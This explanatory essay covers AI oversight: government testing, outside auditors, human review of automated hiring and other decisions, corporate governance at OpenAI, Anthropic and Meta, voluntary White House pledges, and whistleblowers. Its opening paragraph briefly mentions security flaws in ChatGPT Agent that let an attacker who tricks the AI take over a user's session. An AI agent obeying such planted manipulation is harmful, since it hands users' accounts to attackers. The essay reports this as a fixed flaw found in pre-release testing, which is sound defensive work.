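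Still, Brundage and colleagues report that British and American testing before release found safety problems that developers then fixed. CAISI also found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who also tricked the AI could have used them to take control of the user's session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Companies have an obvious interest in fixing such flaws. It is less clear what would happen if a test showed that a company should delay a profitable model for months.

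Relying on government testers also risks capture by the state. Governments can change what their testers look for, as Britain and the United States both did in 2025. The changes left the British institute paying less attention to the sort of discrimination that the warehouse's applicant might face, though they are not in themselves evidence of capture. NIST also says that CAISI's work in the international network aims to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", so outsiders have a reason to want independent confirmation when CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones.

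A government could also gain influence over private evaluators by licensing them. The draft federal bill of June 2026 would have made CAISI the main licensing body, and the FRONTIER Act would give the licensing role to the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. Licensing could keep out evaluators that are incompetent or have conflicts of interest, but an administration could also deny licenses to those that had embarrassed it. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because this keeps any single institution from controlling AI oversight.

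### Why companies limit access

Outside testing poses a serious security risk because every outsider with access is another possible route to a model's weights, and thieves who obtain them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. This is a reason to control access closely rather than refuse it, and other industries already do so. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in locked rooms at the banks they examine and can read the relevant systems but not change them. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on the company's premises and computers can be safer than remote testing, which may expose login details to hackers.

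Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. This justifies withholding information from the public, but it is a weaker reason to withhold it from an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. An evaluator might later join a competitor, but a waiting period can reduce this risk, and the developer's own employees may be able to join one immediately.

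*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that evaluators, like developers, have information to protect. A developer that sees the test questions could train its model to answer them. SecureBio therefore keeps some questions entirely private and gives developers only summary scores on its private tests.

The third reason is speed. Evaluators need engineers' time, and waiting for their results can delay a release while competitors move ahead. However, the estimated price of an AAL-1 audit is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and failures also cause delays. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had temporarily slowed its model development. But evaluators are in shorter supply than developers' money, and a sudden demand for long audits could produce many bad ones.

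Companies also worry that an evaluator may find something embarrassing or illegal. Confidentiality agreements offer limited protection, because a court can order a company to hand over an outside expert's report, as one did after a data breach at the bank Capital One. Protecting a company from deserved embarrassment would defeat the purpose of an evaluation. But while testing is voluntary, a developer that invites scrutiny takes on legal risks that a more secretive rival avoids.

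A legal requirement would remove much of that disadvantage. California passed a law in September 2026 under which the state will approve independent evaluators, but it does not require any developer to use one. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, although the developer will still hire the auditor.

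## Human oversight of individual decisions

Audits and tests measure a system's performance across many cases, so a system can pass them and still be wrong about one person. To catch such mistakes, lawmakers usually rely on human oversight, in which a person can understand, override or stop an AI system. A recruiter may reread applications that software has marked for rejection, a judge may depart from a risk score, and an operator may press a stop button. In theory, the system stays under human control because someone can always overrule it.

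At the warehouse nobody was in a position to refuse, because the recruiter never opened the application that scored 58. To oversee the software, the recruiter would need:

- knowledge of the case, which means the application as well as the score;
- time to read it;
- competence, including some idea of the mistakes the software tends to make;
- authority to advance an applicant whom the software has rejected;
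- no penalty for disagreeing, such as a poor appraisal for working slowly.

The authority to override an AI system is of little use to reviewers who fear being penalized for using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore counts reviewers as having authority only if overriding the system "carries no career cost" in workplaces that measure how many cases they complete.

### What European law demands, and of whom

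Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is addressed mainly to developers. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, they must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, either by building in the means or by telling the deployer what to arrange. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
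- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to choose human overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them. Neither article sets a minimum review time for each case or protects an overseer who disagrees with the system, although a court might read "support" to include both.

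For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so the extra check may be missing where a false match could lead to an arrest.

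The EU AI Act's human oversight duties will not apply to hiring software until December 2027. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on developers and neglects the design and setting that cause automation bias. It also argues that the duty to make overseers aware of this bias will be hard to enforce. A developer can warn about the bias in the manual, but the deployer decides how many cases each person must review.

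Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* lists the exceptions, which include explicit consent and necessity for a contract. Where an exception applies, the person can still ask for a human to intervene. That right helps only people who know the decision was automated, and the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025) warns that they may not know.

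An organisation could try to get around the word "solely" in Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything. In December 2023 the EU's highest court made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency. SCHUFA produced the scores and banks decided whether to lend, but banks refused applicants with low scores "in almost all cases". The court held that the score itself was the decision, so Article 22 bound the agency as well as the bank (Verfassungsblog, 2023). By the same reasoning, the developer that scored the warehouse's applicants might be making automated decisions about them, whatever its contract calls the product.

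Since February 2026, Britain has allowed solely automated decisions subject to safeguards, replacing a general ban, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. But the new law treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". Draft guidance from the data protection regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says that a trained person with authority to change the outcome must consider the relevant information in every case, not just in spot checks, before the decision takes effect.

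Many employers seem to fall short of this. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* drew on voluntary conversations between the regulator and more than 30 employers, and found that many of those automating recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions with too few safeguards. This was not an audit, and employers with something to hide could choose not to take part.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

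Laws like these assume that people can do the job. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and argued that this assumption makes government algorithms more dangerous. The argument runs as follows:

1. Governments justify using risky algorithms by promising that a person will oversee them.
2. People cannot reliably provide the oversight that the policies describe.
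3. The promise therefore makes a faulty algorithm look safe without fixing it.
4. It also moves blame from the leaders and suppliers who chose and designed the system to the person overseeing it.

The documents support the opening premise fairly well. Twenty of them restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, partly because judges could overrule it. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this contradictory because consulting the score is pointless if it must not change any sentence, and if it may, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

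Green's argument rests mostly on the claim that people can't do the oversight expected of them, and he supports it with evidence of two opposite mistakes. Police in London accepted bad advice, judging a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often rejected advice to release defendants, and were harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same risk score. Green adds that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and that explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more. Oversight is also difficult for a more basic reason, which is that agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes.

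### What the experiments found

Studies of human review make two comparisons that are easy to confuse. One compares people who receive a machine's advice with people who do not, which shows whether the advice helps. Testing whether oversight helps requires comparing the machine alone with the machine and a person working together.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations made more accurate predictions about defendants than people who did not. They were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm, so they would have done better by never overriding it.

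*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of real applicants and earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Some had no AI, while others had either a "fair" system that ignored sex and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

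The warning did not make participants more cautious, and they followed both systems equally. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system, and participants discriminated against women when they used the generic one. But they often rejected the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The hiring models had been wrong about 9% of the time (generic) and 16% (fair) in development, and most participants would have earned significantly more by always following them. People can therefore absorb a system's bias even when they reject much of its advice.

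In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Overseers usually work for the organization that deploys the AI, so a recruiter who spots a bias that suits the employer may see no reason to correct it.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much stronger deference. They asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 jobs, with help from simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). With a biased system, they picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, as *BiasLab* (2026) reports. But because the candidates were equally qualified, participants had no reason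 in the applications to reject the AI's choice. The experiment therefore shows that biased advice can decide close calls, but not that people would accept a plainly worse candidate.

There is also evidence that oversight can work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a risk score to decide which families to investigate, and an evaluation that Green cites found that they overrode many of its errors. *Man and machine* reports a 2025 study in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, apparently by using information it lacked well. In an experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations of fairness made people's decisions fairer, which is a counterexample to Green's scepticism about explanations. However, in an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should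 mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after the researchers explained the algorithm and let them use it repeatedly, which supports Green's view.

Together, these studies justify a weaker claim than Green's. Most people are poor at deciding when to override an algorithm, but some do it well, particularly when they have relevant information that the algorithm lacks. A law that only requires a person to be present does nothing to ensure that the person has this skill or information.

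### When review becomes a formality

Suppose the warehouse's software screens 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong, and the employer asks a recruiter to review every decision. Reading an application properly takes four minutes and checking it against the job's requirements takes two more, so a careful recruiter reviews 10 cases an hour. Assume the recruiter corrects 60% of the software's errors and wrongly reverses 5% of its correct decisions.

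The employer then sets a target of 60 cases an hour. Nobody can read more than 15 applications in that time, so at least 45 decisions an hour go through without a full reading. At this pace, the recruiter corrects only 5% of the errors and reverses 1% of the correct decisions. The employer worries that so few overrides will look bad to a regulator and tells the recruiter to reverse one decision in ten. The recruiter has no time to choose well, so chooses which ones at random.

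| Review | Minutes per case | Cases per hour | Errors corrected | Correct decisions reversed | Override rate | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0% | 10% |
| Careful | 6 | 10 | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Hurried | 1 | 60 | 5 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Hurried, with an override quota | 1 | 60 | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% | 18% |

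Careful review takes 100 hours and removes a modest number of mistakes. Reviewers who hurry finish in about 17 hours but leave applicants slightly worse off than no review would, although the employer can truthfully say that a person looked at every case.

The override rate is a poor guide to which kind of review took place. According to Green, European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement with a system as a sign that its decisions are really automated. This test would identify the hurried recruiter but miss the one with a quota, whose override rate is almost the same as the careful recruiter's.

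Review improves on the software only if it corrects more errors than it creates:

**software's error rate × share of errors corrected > software's accuracy × share of correct decisions reversed**

With software that is wrong 10% of the time, the careful recruiter corrects 60 wrong decisions and overturns 45 right ones. If the software were wrong only 2% of the time, the same recruiter would correct 12 and overturn 49, raising the error rate from 2% to 5.7%. Accurate software therefore needs a better reviewer, or one who looks only at cases where a person is likely to know more than the software.

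Some cases need only a few seconds, such as an application for a driving job from someone without a licence, so speed alone does not prove that a review is meaningless. Judging the review requires knowing how many of the software's mistakes the reviewer catches, which most employers cannot easily find out.

### Conditions for effective oversight, and how to test them

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. To detect a problem, overseers must have the right information, notice the warning signs in it and interpret them correctly. To act, they need authority, skill, willingness and an understanding of the situation. The action must also be feasible, which it may not be if every intervention costs the organisation money or delays its work.

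Some faults can't be seen by reviewing one case at a time. A recruiter might find nothing odd in any single rejection even if the software rejects women far more often than men. The framework therefore adds people who examine results over weeks and can have the system retrained, and others who enforce legal duties. But when Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

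Testing whether any of this works is difficult because it requires knowing the right answers. An employer can see how its hires perform, but it seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants complained of this lack of feedback. A deployer could add cases with known errors to the normal workload and count how many the reviewer catches. This would quickly expose the hurried recruiter. But the test covers only mistakes that somebody already recognises, and a reviewer who suspects a test may work more carefully than usual.

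Gaube and colleagues tried the framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped clarify who was responsible for what, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm. They also note that reviewing decisions as they happen may be infeasible when several AI agents act together.

### Blame without control

A reviewer who cannot prevent errors can still be blamed for them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver in a crash, except that the human operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

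One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading operators relied on was misleading. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the blocked pipe that set off the accident, but the press blamed "human error". Elish sees a similar pattern in the aftermath of a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the car and take over in an emergency, faced possible charges of manslaughter.

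Elish objects to blaming the last person involved while ignoring those who designed the controls, set the workload or postponed the repairs. She does not deny that operators make mistakes, and those at Three Mile Island made serious ones. Excusing every overseer would also remove a reason to be careful.

In Detroit, blaming individual police officers for a facial recognition error benefited both the technology's suppliers and the police department. Police there arrested a Black man after a false match, the first known case of its kind in the United States. All three companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green argues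 that no reviewer could have made such a system acceptable.

Human review that is only a formality can benefit a private deployer even when nothing goes wrong. If a recruiter spends a minute on each applicant and regulators accept this as meaningful involvement, the employer avoids the rules on solely automated decisions. The recruiter's involvement also strengthens the developer's claim that it only sold a tool, although how much this reduces the developer's legal liability depends on each country's rules.

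Human oversight gives a public agency an answer to its critics. Austria's employment service praised an algorithm for sorting jobseekers as objective and precise, then defended it as only a "second opinion" when people objected. Benefits offices and armed forces can make the same defence of systems that select people for investigation or attack.

These gains alone do not prove capture, since an agency may sincerely believe that its staff catch errors. Carpenter and Moss's test would also require evidence of deliberate action, such as managers who knew that a review took six minutes, allowed only one minute, and still cited it as a safeguard. Records of targets, staffing and overrides could show whether this happened, but the deployer usually holds them.

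Green proposes holding the people who choose a system accountable for it. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then win public approval. Elected bodies might still approve a bad system, particularly if it saves money. The proposal also covers only government, so managers and directors at a private warehouse could still decide to rely on a hurried recruiter for oversight.

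## Company boards, safety policies and voluntary pledges

A company's directors can overrule managers who rely on a rushed review or want to release a model too early. But directors normally answer to shareholders, who may profit from those decisions. Several AI companies have therefore limited their own freedom, for example by letting a nonprofit choose the directors or by publishing rules about when they will hold a model back. The value of these limits depends on who can change and enforce them.

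| Promise | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| A nonprofit appoints the directors (OpenAI) | The nonprofit's board, within its charitable purpose | State attorneys general |
| A trust appoints directors (Anthropic) | The trustees with the company, or a large supermajority of shareholders without the trustees | The company and some long-standing shareholders |
| A public-benefit charter | The directors and a majority of shareholders' votes | Shareholders with a big enough stake |
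| A safety policy | The company's board | Usually nobody outside the company, though California can act against the largest developers |
| An outside board (Meta) | Meta, the outside board and the trustees who fund it, acting together | Mostly public pressure |
| A public pledge | The company, at any time | Nobody, unless the pledge misleads consumers or investors |

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public-benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their charters must name a public purpose, and their directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' profits and the interests of people the company affects. The law largely leaves the balance to the directors and gives members of the public no claim against them based on the public purpose. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million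 worth if that is less. If the warehouse software's developer had a charter that promised fair hiring, the applicant with 58 points could not sue to enforce it, but a pension fund with enough shares could.

A company can also give up its status as a benefit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI began as one in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024.

### OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, but it capped their returns and left the nonprofit's board in control. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of making sure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity.

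On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no example. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the company but had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him soon left the board.

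There is mixed evidence for the common view that Sam Altman's return to OpenAI after the board dismissed him was a victory of profit over safety. A law firm hired by OpenAI reported in March 2024 that trust had broken down between Altman and the board, that concern about product safety had not caused the dismissal, and that the directors had acted within their authority. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

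The crisis at OpenAI shows that legal control may give a board little power when the staff and the money can leave. The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its employees or Microsoft's computers. They also weakened their position by failing to explain the decision to the people whose support they needed.

### The conditions set by two attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which its nonprofit would own shares in the company but no longer control it. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than its founders had expected and that investors wanted conventional shares. Critics, including former employees, objected that the nonprofit would give up control of the technology it existed to supervise. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, the company agreed to leave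 the nonprofit in charge.

The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public-benefit corporation, and the cap on investors' returns disappeared. The attorneys general allowed this on several conditions:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On matters of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
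- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt the release of a model.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

These conditions are stronger than a promise OpenAI made to itself, because an attorney general can go to court over them. But the attorney general first has to find out that something has gone wrong. The foundation's power also depends on its directors being willing to oppose the company, and almost the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect.

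Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the committee works. *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a Just Security essay by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, points out that the committee's decisions are not public. The essay also criticises the committee for not stopping OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT, despite warnings about privacy and medical risks. The addition of these features is weak evidence that the committee failed, since it may have examined them and judged them acceptable.

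The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a more serious test. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the break-in. The attack came mainly from an internal prototype, so a power to halt releases would have done little to stop it. The committee could have demanded better internal safeguards, but only if someone had told it about the employees' concerns.

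### Anthropic's trust and its stock-market listing

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors, rising in stages to a majority of the board. The trustees cannot have a financial stake in the company, and they choose their own successors. Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, arguing that shareholders alone might neglect dangers that fall on everyone else.

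A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experimental arrangement, which is reasonable, since trustees who answer to nobody could also make bad decisions. But this override makes the trust strongest when shareholders are divided or indifferent. When Anthropic announced the trust, it did not say how large the supermajority had to be.

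The trust has not faced a crisis like the one OpenAI's board faced in 2023. The trust's directors would face a similar difficulty if they dismissed a popular chief executive, because staff could leave and investors could stop providing money.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when its prospectus leaked in September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a Reuters report that the prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. New shareholders who bought at that valuation would have a strong reason to object if the trust's directors held back a profitable model.

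The listing would also allow many more shareholders to sue to enforce the public-benefit charter. Without a listing, they would need 2% of the shares, which would cost $40 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Few investors could afford that. Once the company is listed, shares worth $2 million, or one millionth of the company, would be enough. Shareholders would probably still lose unless the directors' decision was extreme, because Delaware law gives directors wide discretion.

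Securities law also lets investors sue a listed company that misleads them. According to Basu, Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning informs investors and helps protect the company from claims that it hid the danger, but Anthropic can issue it without making any model safer.

Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay would spare the company some pressure from public shareholders. But Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the time from private investors, who also expect a return.

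### Safety policies and Anthropic's 2026 change

A safety policy states in advance what a company will do if a model becomes able to cause a particular kind of harm. The company tests the model against a threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must apply stated safeguards before releasing it. Under a stricter policy, the company must also stop training more capable models until the safeguards are ready.

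Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a general promise not to train or release models until adequate safeguards were in place. The company abandoned that promise in February 2026. Its chief scientist, quoted in a Just Security essay, said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic instead promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a list of safety goals.

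The essay accuses Anthropic of "quietly gutting" the policy's main safeguard. "Quietly" seems unfair, since Anthropic announced the new version and gave its reasons, which are worth considering. If one careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the danger from the rivals' models remains, and the careful developer loses customers, researchers and influence over the rest of the industry.

But competition was foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and received credit for it. A commitment to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company. If it lapses because competitors are moving fast, it offers little protection during a race, when people who might be harmed need it most.

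OpenAI had already written a similar exception into its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, which since April 2025 has allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

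California's frontier AI law makes safety policies partly enforceable. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The state has much less power to stop a developer from weakening its framework. The developer can rewrite it as long as the new version covers the topics the law lists and the developer publishes it, with reasons for the change, within 30 days.

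Anthropic's change is hard to classify as capture. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a company captures a mechanism by diverting it from the public interest, but Anthropic's own board always had the authority to amend the policy. Outsiders who relied on the policy wrongly treated a statement of intent as a constraint.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, went further by letting an outside Oversight Board overrule it. The Board began taking cases in 2020. Users can appeal Meta's decision to remove or keep a post, and Meta can refer cases itself, but the Board chooses only a small number to hear. Meta must carry out the Board's decision on a post unless that would break the law, but it can reject the Board's wider policy recommendations.

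Meta chose many of the first members, including the person who wrote the Just Security essay. The Board now has 21 members and recruits new ones itself. Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the Board, with an initial $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million announced in 2022. The trust prevents Meta from withholding salaries after an unwelcome decision, but it does not oblige Meta to provide more money when the funds run out.

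The Board has used its powers against Meta. A Just Security essay by a Board member describes a case in which Meta removed a video by the Taiwanese authorities warning about scams, then restored it after the Board overruled the removal. In 2021 the Board upheld Meta's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that it had no time limit, and Meta then set one of two years. The essay says that Meta's funding has not compromised the Board's independence. Its author has an obvious interest in saying so, but the public decisions against Meta support her.

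Meta's control over information has been a bigger problem. Its cross-check system gave posts by celebrities, politicians and other prominent users extra review before any removal. In 2021, after press reports revealed how widely Meta used the system, the Oversight Board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about it. The Board could ask about cross-check, but it depended on Meta for a complete answer.

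Large policy changes can also bypass the Board. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board later complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. The Board could make recommendations about the changes but not reverse them.

The Board also cannot issue binding decisions on how Meta ranks posts, sells advertising or releases AI models. Meta plans to use AI for more of its content moderation and to rely less on outside moderators. The Board can correct some of the AI's mistakes, but Meta will choose the system and decide how many mistakes are acceptable. A similar board for the warehouse could order the recruiter to read the application that scored 58 but could not lower the cut-off for everyone else.

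The essay recommends the model to AI companies, with changes such as funding from the whole industry and a mandate to act before harm occurs. Meta's experience suggests that a company will accept binding decisions from a body it pays for, but Meta accepted them on individual posts, where losing does it little harm. Delaying a frontier model might cost its developer billions of dollars, and no leading developer has created a body with the power to do so that is independent of its own corporate structure.

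### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments with President Joe Biden's administration. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* included internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts. Eight more companies signed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple joined in 2024.

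The companies also promised to protect model weights, share information about risks, publish their models' limitations and develop ways to identify AI-generated images and sound. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies agreed to test their models but did not say what kind of result would stop a release, or whether senior managers had to see the results before deciding.

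*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, 2025) scored the public disclosures of 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could protect its weights well and say little about how, since the details might help a thief. OpenAI could also score high and still have the security failures that came to light in 2026. But the public had no other way to check, and a company that publishes no evidence cannot expect people to assume it kept its promise. Wang therefore recommends more public transparency and more precise commitments.

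Ee and O'Brien wondered whether the commitments would lead to regulation or block it. They seemed to lead to it at first, when an executive order in October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Congress had passed any law to replace it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* argues that voluntary rules were never meant to be permanent, and warns of a decade of commitments without enforceable accountability.

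### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, or the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed voluntary commitments in 2023, did not sign.

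Trump published the accord, one page of text and one of signatures, on his social media platform, Truth Social. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that developers of frontier models should establish under the accord.

| Layer | What the accord asks for | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and steps to stop unintended hacking | How much risk is too much |
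| Internal checks | A team that confirms the controls work and problems get fixed | The team's size and whom it reports to day to day |
| Outside audit | An independent auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Which auditor to hire, and what it may see and publish |
| Board committee | Independent directors who receive the reports and ensure that problems get fixed | Who counts as independent |

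The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no legal duty, though it leaves open the possibility that the measures should eventually become law. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no announced means of enforcing it.

The signers argue that the accord was a first step. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei used similar words. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also calls the accord a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves other questions open.

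The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by covering models during training as well as before release, which matters for internal prototypes, and by requiring someone to tell the directors about problems. A joint promise could in principle answer Anthropic's objection to acting alone, since no signer would lose ground to the other five by keeping it. But the accord does not name a danger at which all six would stop, so it leaves that objection largely unanswered.

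Critics object that the companies will judge themselves. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets them define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Trump answered a related worry by saying that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misused AI. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers about their own conduct. Even the commission might struggle to prove that a company had broken such a vague promise.

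The accord could also help the companies by preventing stronger rules. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies had access to the administration. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord, and he and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

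This does not prove that the companies used the accord to prevent a law. Trump already opposed new AI rules, Congress had failed to agree on any, and Amodei was publicly asking for more to be done. The government also has considerable power over the signers, so the accord may reflect the president's wishes as much as theirs. Anyone repeating Wang's exercise with the 2026 promises will depend on what the companies choose to publish, because none of the four layers requires them to publish an audit.

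## Whistleblowers and independent researchers

When a company decides what to publish about its own AI, regulators, courts and reporters need another source of information to contradict it. That source is usually an employee who has seen what the company left out, or an outside researcher who has tested the product.

Suppose an engineer at the company that developed the warehouse's software suspects that it marks women down. To notice the problem, she needed access to many applicants' scores and a reason to sort them by sex. She now needs a record, since few people will act on her memory of a chart, but copying the chart may break her confidentiality agreement. She then has to disclose it to someone who has the power to act and who believes her over the developer's other specialists. Afterwards she may lose her job, her shares and her prospects in a small industry. If the developer makes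 her fear those losses enough, it can keep her quiet without blocking any of the earlier steps.

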